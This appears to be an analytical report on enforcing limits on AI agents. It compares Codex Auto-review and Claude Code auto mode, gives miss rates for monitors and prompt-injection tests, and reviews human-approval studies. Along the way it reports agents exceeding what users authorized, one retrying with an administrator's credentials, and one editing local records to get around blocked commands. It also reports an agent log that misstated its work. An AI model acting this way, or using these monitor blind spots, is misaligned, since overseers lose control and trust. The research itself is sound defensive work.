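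A supervisor can still find fault with a firm that chose its own limit. If a bank's policy requires approval for new payees and the supervisor finds in the logs that an agent paid 40 of them without it, the bank has broken its own rule. The supervisor would find it much harder to show that a bank that required 95% reliability should have required 99%.

### Should firms choose their own success rate?

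A firm usually knows its work better than a regulator does. The trade association GFMA (2026) notes in its response to the FSB's draft that its members have long used AI in many applications, so they should have records of what went wrong and what it cost. The costs of errors and reviews, and therefore the break-even rate, also vary between firms.

Review can also be expensive. The Business Times article cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Halving review could cut those costs by more than a third if review costs fell in proportion. A rule that required too much review could make a useful agent uneconomic. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the limits of human review at scale as a major influence on the FSB's draft, which accepts that AI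 may have to do some of the monitoring while people remain accountable.

However, a firm that calculates its own costs correctly can still choose a threshold that is bad for everyone else. Suppose a bank's agent freezes accounts it suspects of fraud. A wrongly frozen account costs the bank $20 in staff time and the customer $400 in missed payments and late fees. If a review costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, the bank saves money by dropping review once the agent is right more than 87.5% of the time. If the bank also counted the customer's loss, the break-even rate would be 99.4%. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, the bank would therefore drop review, and the agent would wrongly freeze one in 20 of the accounts it acted on.

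Liability can narrow this gap by making the bank pay for its customers' losses, and the FCA's Consumer Duty already requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. But many customers never complain, and competitors can charge less by reviewing less. Firms may also overstate their controls. EthicAI told the FSB in its *Response to Consultation* that independent assessors' findings differ from what organizations attest to. EthicAI sells such assessments, so it has an interest in the claim, but supervisors who rely on firms' own statements should expect some of them to be wrong.

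The case for a regulator setting the reliability threshold itself is strongest where many firms use agents for the same narrow job and errors mainly hurt people outside the firm. Freezing accounts is a good candidate. Elsewhere, a regulator could let each firm choose its own threshold but require it to do so before testing, include customers' losses in the calculation, and report the number of test cases and the lower confidence bound. The AI Act already includes some of these requirements for high-risk uses.

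Near-miss reports could help regulators set reliability thresholds, provided that firms also report how many actions their agents took. Forty wrongly frozen accounts would be a poor record for an agent that froze 400 accounts but a good one for an agent that froze 40,000.

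## How is a limit on an agent enforced in software?

A company that limits an agent, by choice or because the law requires it, needs software to enforce the limit. Suppose a customer asks the refund desk to pay $300 for a returned coat into a new bank account. If the agent made this payment on its own, it would break two of the shop's rules, the $30 cap and the ban on changing bank details. Seven layers could stop the agent if it tried.

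| Layer | How it could stop the payment | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model declines because its developer trained it to refuse such requests | Probabilistic |
| Limited credentials | The agent's login can read bank details but can't change them | Deterministic |
| Isolation | The agent's computer can reach only the shop's own systems, so it can't pay through another service | Deterministic |
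| Allow and deny rules | A rule blocks any command that changes bank details | Deterministic |
| Action classifier | A second model judges whether the shop authorized the payment | Probabilistic |
| Confirmation | The agent pauses until an employee approves | Depends on what triggers the pause |
| Spending limit | The payment service rejects refunds over $30 that lack an employee's approval | Deterministic |

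A deterministic layer always treats identical requests the same way, so a tester can check it once and rely on the result until someone changes the software. A probabilistic layer depends on a model's judgment and misses some of the requests it should stop. Deterministic layers can still be wrong. A $30 refund limit stops every $31 refund but allows any number of mistaken $30 ones, and a rule that matches the text of a command covers only the wordings its author anticipated.

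Either the software or the model's training can make an agent ask for confirmation. If the payment service requires an employee's approval, the agent always pauses, but a model trained to ask will sometimes fail to do so. In both cases, the employee may approve a bad payment.

Adding layers of protection helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Suppose a model fails to refuse 11% of forbidden transfers and a classifier misses 17%. About 2% of forbidden transfers get past both if the failures are independent, but as many as 11% could if the same confusing requests defeat both layers.

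### Written instructions and enforced rules

The shop could also tell the agent never to change bank details, but an instruction is weaker than a permission rule. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, instructions influence what the model tries to do, while the program around the model enforces the permission rules. The program checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a deny rule overrides even a very broad allow rule.

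*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four programming agents with and without an enforcing gate. With the gate, agents requested a forbidden route in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate refused each time. It refused one agent seven times as the agent tried different credentials, including an administrator's. With a neutral instructions file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The same agent made all the refused requests, so the others mostly behaved well without being stopped. Attempts were rare, and the study's preset tests were inconclusive.

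OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, relies heavily on isolation. On a user's own computer, the operating system confines the agent to a sandbox, usually the current project folder, with network access off by default. An early version that ran on OpenAI's servers used a deterministic layer to back up a probabilistic one. OpenAI found that the model, codex-1, refused 97% and 98% of malware requests in two tests. It also ran the model in a container with no internet access, so the agent couldn't attack a website even if the model failed to refuse a request.

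### OpenAI's confirmation rates in 2025

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. It trained Operator to ask the user before finalizing actions with outside effects, such as submitting a purchase or sending an email. In May, OpenAI (2025) reported that the original version had asked before 92% of the actions that required it. A new version based on the o3 model asked before 94%, including every financial transaction in the test set. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July, gave results for a new agent and different figures for both versions of Operator.

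| Agent | Confirmation rate, May report | Confirmation rate, July report | Financial transactions confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January) | 92% | 90.8% | Not given |
| o3 Operator (May) | 94% | 92.1% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent (July) | Not yet released | 91.0% | 100% |

The Operators' own scores fell between the May and July reports, so the test or its grading had probably changed. The difference between the May figure of 94% and the July figure of 91.0% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's agents had become worse at asking. On the July figures, all three agents are about equal. OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the evaluation.

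The ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation more reliably where failing to ask would matter most. In testing, it asked before every change to permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI doesn't give the number of test cases, so outsiders can't calculate a lower confidence bound for these rates.

OpenAI added "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email and bank accounts. The agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This ensures that somebody is there but not that they are following what the agent does.

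OpenAI trained the ChatGPT agent to refuse some tasks even with the user's approval, including gambling and transfers between financial accounts. It refused 97% of disallowed financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89% of high-stakes ones such as transfers, compared with 92% for the original Operator and 98% for the o3 version. An 89% refusal rate does not reliably enforce a ban. The confirmation requirement might catch many of the remaining 11%, but the user can then approve a transfer that the agent was supposed to refuse.

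### Codex Auto-review

Frequent confirmation requests are a burden for people who use programming agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use a second model to handle most of these requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version. Codex works freely inside its sandbox, and a separate agent decides whether to allow actions outside it.

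In the researchers' illustration from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

We can learn little about safety from the seven denials, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous. The separate safety tests are more informative. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent did more than the user wanted. It was also tested on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. It caught 99.3% of those designed to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included,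 though the researchers argue that most of the additional misses weren't serious.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved in real sessions. The remaining 0.9% is its false-alarm rate only if the users were always right, and they may have approved some dangerous requests.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a system that reviews Codex's actions only when they would cross the sandbox boundary. The system interrupts Codex after three consecutive denials, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again. OpenAI warns that Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee". It also wouldn't stop Codex from ruining files that it may already edit, because it doesn't review those edits.

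### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic's equivalent for Claude Code is auto mode. By November 2026, Anthropic had made it the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

- **Tier 1** covers actions that only read, such as searching files, and actions that the user has allowed in advance. They run without a check by the classifier.
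- **Tier 2** covers edits to files in the project folder. These also run unchecked, because programmers normally use version control, which lets them review and undo edits.
- **Tier 3** covers everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project folder. The classifier judges each of these before it runs.

Very broad permissions would defeat this arrangement, so auto mode suspends them. If a user has allowed every shell command, for example, Claude Code ignores that permission and sends the commands to the classifier. Deny rules still apply, and they take effect before an action reaches the classifier. Anthropic has since added exceptions to Tier 2, and edits to certain protected files now go to the classifier.

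The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model processes the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so Anthropic runs the slower reasoning on only a small share of them.

Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. An agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. But if an agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked it up or invented it. OpenAI's reviewer does see tool results and the agent's visible updates. When Anthropic tried including this material,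 its classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's wishes.

Two other checks cover what the classifier would otherwise miss. A separate filter scans tool results for hidden instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the results. When Claude delegates work to another agent, the classifier checks the assignment beforehand and the completed work afterwards.

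### Block rules and hard denials

At launch, auto mode had more than 20 default block rules in four groups:

- **Destroy or exfiltrate:** causing irreversible loss or sending internal data outside, such as by deleting cloud storage in bulk.
- **Degrade security posture:** making a system harder to monitor or defend, such as by turning off its logs.
- **Cross trust boundaries:** relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as running code from an unknown source, or searching for passwords it can use.
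- **Bypass review or affect others:** skipping safeguards on shared systems, such as by canceling a colleague's job.

The default list has since grown. It now includes merging a code change that no person has approved and disabling tests that protect security.

Anthropic divides these rules into hard denials, which block an action whatever the user wants, and soft denials, which an exception or a sufficiently specific request can override. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. The built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration. A user who still wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

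A hard denial is less certain than a deny rule, because the classifier has to recognize that an action falls under it. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule that an administrator controls. Limits that a user states in conversation are also less certain than a deny rule. The classifier applies a message such as "don't push", but the limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message.

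When the classifier blocks an action, Claude is notified and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions manually. Ordinary false alarms would rarely trigger this pause, since at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions on average to accumulate 20 blocks. Three blocks in a row suggest that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems.

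The cutoff matters because repeated attempts make it more likely that one will get past a probabilistic check. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three attempts did would be 43%.

When no user was present, Anthropic's original design ended the run at the cutoff. According to its current documentation, Claude keeps working, but the blocked action still doesn't run. These runs start in manual mode by default, so Claude Code denies any action that needs approval and doesn't have it.

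### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic published the first results for auto mode in March 2026, when the classifier ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions in employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

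An action is overeager if the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later.

Auto mode's second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it raises the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. A company that can tolerate more false alarms, or that would be harmed more by a missed action, might prefer the fast filter alone.

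A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases is about nine misses, so the true rate for cases like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30% (the exact binomial 95% confidence interval). This range is approximate because the fast filter's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, which suggests that Anthropic averaged several runs or weighted the cases. The interval for synthetic leaks is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, but real leaks may not resemble the ones Anthropic generated.

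The sample could also be biased. The test set can't include overeager actions that nobody ever noticed, and those may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

If dangerous actions are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. That is a good reason for Claude to try another approach after a block instead of ending the session.

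In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic couldn't fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions without losing more than it gained. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems.

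### Why an outside test found 81% misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested this weakness with 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, canceling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. They varied how specific each request was, how many items it could apply to and how much was at stake. For each request, a fixed policy determined which items the user had authorized the agent to touch.

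For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" while similar jobs belonged to other tickets or other people. Canceling any of the other jobs counted as unsafe. The agent, Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

| | Anthropic's overeager set | Ji and colleagues' test |
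|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Real sessions at Anthropic | Requests written to be ambiguous |
| What counted as dangerous | An employee denied or later flagged the action | The action affected anything outside the authorized list |
| Dangerous actions | 52 | 142 |
| Miss rate | 17% | 81.0% overall, 70.3% for actions the classifier saw |

Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two test sets are so different. Neither number is auto mode's general miss rate. The rate may be much lower than 81% for a user who names the exact item, and much higher than 17% for one who gives vague orders on a crowded system.

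Part of the gap comes from Tier 2. The test environments kept records of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited the records directly. Auto mode doesn't send such edits to the classifier, so all 51 unsafe ones went through. In most programming projects, editing a local file doesn't cancel a job or delete anything in the cloud, so the test may exaggerate how often this matters. A company that keeps live records in its project folder should protect them with a deny rule or move them elsewhere.

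The classifier's own judgments were still poor. It missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it examined and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 31.9%. File-removal tasks accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, but even without them, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unsafe actions, or 64%. It was more cautious in high-risk settings, where the overall miss rate was 74.7%, compared with 88.1% in low-risk ones. The false-alarm rate was also higher, at 34.8% compared with 9.2%.

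To test whether auto mode helped, the researchers repeated the 128 requests without it. The agent completed 38 tasks safely without auto mode and 42 with it. With auto mode, it safely completed five more tasks that involved restarting services, because the classifier blocked unauthorized restarts, and one fewer that involved removing stored files. Results for the other two kinds of work didn't change.

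The study has weaknesses. Another Claude model labeled each action as safe or unsafe, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. The study also covers the early 2026 version of the classifier, and Anthropic has since changed the default model to Sonnet 5 and given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work.

### Who decides what the user authorized?

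Measuring either miss rate requires knowing which actions the user authorized, and people often disagree about that. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people independently judged 106 actions from simulated office tasks and reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority matched the benchmark's official answer 72 times.

If a quarter of the cases in a test are debatable, a classifier's miss rate depends heavily on who labels them. A shop can avoid much of this disagreement by writing down in advance what its agent may do. Everyone can agree whether a refund exceeds $30, but may disagree about whether "sort this customer out" authorizes a refund.

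An action can also do damage even when the user asked for it by name. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that users had requested and auto mode allowed. One deployed a program but overwrote its source code, and the other updated a database but deleted three tables. The users presumably didn't expect these side effects.

The paper proposes running a command in a sandbox first and giving the approving model a short report of what changed. In its tests, the typical approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task. A trial run is harder when the action has effects outside the computer. The shop can test a database update on a copy, but it can't send a customer $300 as a test.

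### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer tests, including a comparison with human reviewers. The research company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On other attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the attacks Apollo had shared.

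Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injections against Claude Code and Codex. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

The zero is weaker evidence for auto mode's classifier than it seems, because the attacks almost never worked on recent Claude models without it. With auto mode off, their average success rate was 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. By contrast, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with GPT-5.6 Sol in full-access mode, so Auto-review prevented roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

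Repetition also weakens the evidence. If the 720 runs were independent, zero successes would suggest a true success rate below about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always came out the same way, there would be only 72 independent cases, and the upper bound would be about 4%. Trajectory Labs did not test the safeguards built into the companies' own browser products. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

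### Limits on websites

A company can also limit where an agent goes. OpenAI kept the ChatGPT agent from visiting certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activities. It restricted the agent's command line further, allowing downloads only of images and some datasets, such as official government statistics. In Codex's browser tool, each new website needs approval, which Auto-review can give. When Codex operates other apps on the computer, it still has to ask the user for access to each one.

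Auto mode in Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, by default allows visits to sites that the user has named or the company trusts. It blocks actions that could send page content or login details to a different site. Claude Code combines a classifier with a fixed network limit. When a command in its sandbox needs the internet, Claude lists the addresses required and the classifier reviews the list. If the classifier approves, the sandbox opens those addresses for that one command. The classifier could approve a bad address, but the command can't connect to any address that isn't on the list.

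A list of blocked sites leaves the agent free to visit any harmful site that nobody has listed yet. A list of allowed sites is safer but stops the agent whenever it needs a site that isn't on the list. An allowed list suits the refund desk because the agent may need only the shop's own systems, the payment service and a few couriers' tracking pages. Checking an address is deterministic, but it doesn't make the page trustworthy. Even a courier's site could display a stranger's message containing hidden instructions.

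### Spending limits and signed mandates

The ChatGPT agent's payment safeguards depend on the kind of transaction. It asks before making a purchase and is supposed to refuse a bank transfer. A spending limit depends on the amount instead, and it works best when the payment service enforces it, because the agent can't change the service's software. If the service also caps a shop's daily total at $600, an agent that keeps repeating a mistake can lose no more than that in a day.

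When an agent shops for a customer, the seller and the bank need to know what the customer agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates for this, which are digital records of the customer's instructions with a cryptographic signature. Anyone can verify the signature, and it no longer matches if someone alters the record.

If the customer is present, they sign a mandate for the exact items and price, which works like a confirmation that the seller and the bank can check later. If the customer is away, they sign a mandate in advance with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date, and the agent may buy when it finds an item that meets those conditions.

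Suppose a customer gives an agent a mandate to buy "a warm winter coat for up to $200" by Friday. Software can reject a $210 coat, a purchase on Saturday, or a mandate with an altered price. If it also records which mandates the agent has used, it can reject a second coat. It can't as easily determine whether a $190 coat is warm or whether the seller will send it. The customer can reduce these risks by naming a particular coat and shop, but that leaves less for the agent to do.

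## Does human approval catch an agent's errors?

A company that relies on confirmations, refund approvals or signed mandates assumes that the person approving an action will notice if it is bad and refuse it. Recent studies suggest that people who approve one small action after another often don't, though the share of bad actions they miss varies widely between studies.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

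Anthropic published an experiment on human approval in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

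The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the share of commands stopped by both, by only the testers, by only the classifier, and by neither.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
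| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. At their usual rate, the testers would have caught about 16, so those commands were probably harder for people to catch too.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Part of the decline may be a selection effect, since the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

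### How far the result carries

With so many testers, chance is a minor concern (the 95% confidence interval for the 13.6% is about 12% to 16%). The artificial test environment is a bigger concern, because a bad command couldn't destroy anything the testers cared about.

This could exaggerate automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four, all of which had experts doing tasks that fitted their real work. When studies with such experts and tasks did find the bias, the evidence was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants in the studies without them had no incentive to check. A programmer who could lose a week's work might catch far more than 13.6%.

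The choice of commands also favored the classifier. It does best when the danger is clear from the command itself, and Ji and colleagues found that it did badly when the danger depended on which items the user had meant. Users know what they meant, so they might do better than the classifier on such cases, but the experiment didn't test this.

Anthropic was also assessing its own product. It doesn't report how many different commands it used, or how often the testers and the classifier stopped harmless ones in this experiment. The second omission matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

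The experiment is therefore good evidence that people miss most dangerous commands in a long run of routine prompts, at least when they have little at stake. It provides almost no evidence about how well an expert would review a single database change in ten minutes. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

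### What users approve in practice

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that users engage more with a decision about the whole job than with a request to run one command. It doesn't measure attention directly, though, because people may reject a plan when they would prefer a different approach.

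Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of the 105, actions had run without individual approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action.

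Treating repeated approval as a sign of what people want is risky. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. If software learned from a tired employee's clicks to stop asking about refunds, later refunds would go unchecked too.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

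Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These sessions were not randomly assigned to manual approval or auto mode, and people may choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's own customer report, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches from auto mode to checking each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions could contain more serious harm even if manual review works better.

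The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose the safety system flags one in 1,000 auto mode sessions and one in 3,000 manual ones. Flagged harm would then occur in 2.4 per 100,000 auto mode sessions and 2.1 per 100,000 manual ones, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates or the number of sessions. A model, rather than people, graded the sessions, so any bias in it could affect the result. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

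### Independent studies of reviewers

People did considerably better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action still approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Most let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which seems harmless, but 35% also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

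These participants refused about 60% of the bad actions, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. They saw plain-language descriptions instead of commands and answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which involved a bad action. Any of these differences could have helped them catch more, and a real agent's errors are usually much rarer.

Even people who can watch and correct an agent miss its mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 employees of a large technology company supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, one participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the cart had only two.

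*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from everyday work. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the reviewers' first tenth of reviews to their last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

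Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation for why reviewers approved more and commented less, but they didn't measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers would have been right to approve more and would have had less to comment on. The study therefore can't establish that reviewers checked less carefully or let more bad code through.

### What improves review

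A common proposal is to ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests reviewing plans before an agent carries them out, and letting people modify an action instead of only accepting or rejecting it. At the refund desk, an employee could review one customer's whole case instead of approving each lookup and message.

But cutting the number of prompts isn't enough. In another group in Yan's experiment, a model handled eight harmless actions and left ten for people to decide, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants approved 46.1% of those seven, doing no better than the people who saw all 18 prompts. A third group wrote standing rules for categories such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they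 were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

Approving a plan can also create false assurance. For example, an employee who approves "refund this customer" hasn't checked which account the agent later pays. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites that study as evidence that developers treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

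#### Information and time

The evidence is better for improving what the reviewer sees. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent had filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier.

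| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

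Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganizing that information seems to have helped too, but the 95% interval for that difference includes zero. The best display also took people twice as long to review as the simplest one and led them to refuse more harmless requests. At 33 seconds each, 50 approvals take almost half an hour, so a company that wants this kind of review has to ask for approval less often.

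A display can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display on 12 people, who found errors faster but were hardly more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of hospital clinicians, found that hiding an AI's uncertain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but made the clinicians miss more cases.

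#### The freedom to refuse

For human approval to catch errors, refusing has to be about as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. If an employee can approve a refund with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, the employee will approve more refunds.

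Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers who know the work and don't benefit from approving it, and dropping output targets that discourage scrutiny. They also suggest breaks, rotation and having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. At the refund desk, an employee would work out the refund first, and software would flag any difference from the agent's amount. This check takes nearly as long as doing the job without an agent, so it suits large refunds better than small ones. The paper draws on decades of research into automation but doesn't test its package of measures on people who supervise agents.

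#### Seeded errors

An opinion article in The Business Times argues that banks need evidence of where human intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. One way to get this evidence is to plant known errors among real cases, which is essentially what Anthropic did with its testers. A shop can do the same with its own employees and refunds, which avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's design.

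Suppose an employee reviews 1,000 refunds a month and the owner adds 50 wrong ones, which the payment service will reject even if the employee approves them. If the employee catches 40 of the 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. The owner can use that estimate in the break-even formula instead of a guess. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, such as mistakes with discount codes, because obvious errors, such as a refund far larger than the purchase, would test very little.

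Planting errors may also make the employee more alert than usual. If the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, the 50 extra errors make mistakes nearly six times as common. The owner should therefore keep planting errors or treat the 80% as optimistic. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training.

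### Is "as safe as an average user" good enough?

Anthropic says it tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". This is a reasonable test for a change of default, because it compares the classifier with what people do instead of with an ideal reviewer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

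In Anthropic's experiment, the testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116. Switching to auto mode would reduce the number that get through unless it led agents to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands. People do give agents more freedom in auto mode, and Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Longer runs don't necessarily contain more dangerous commands, but a fair comparison would measure harm per month as well as the share of commands blocked.

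The average user is a poor baseline for deciding how safe an agent should be. Users catch fewer dangerous commands as they get tired, so a classifier that caught only 6% of them would do better than Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts. A developer could make its classifier look better by sending users more prompts.

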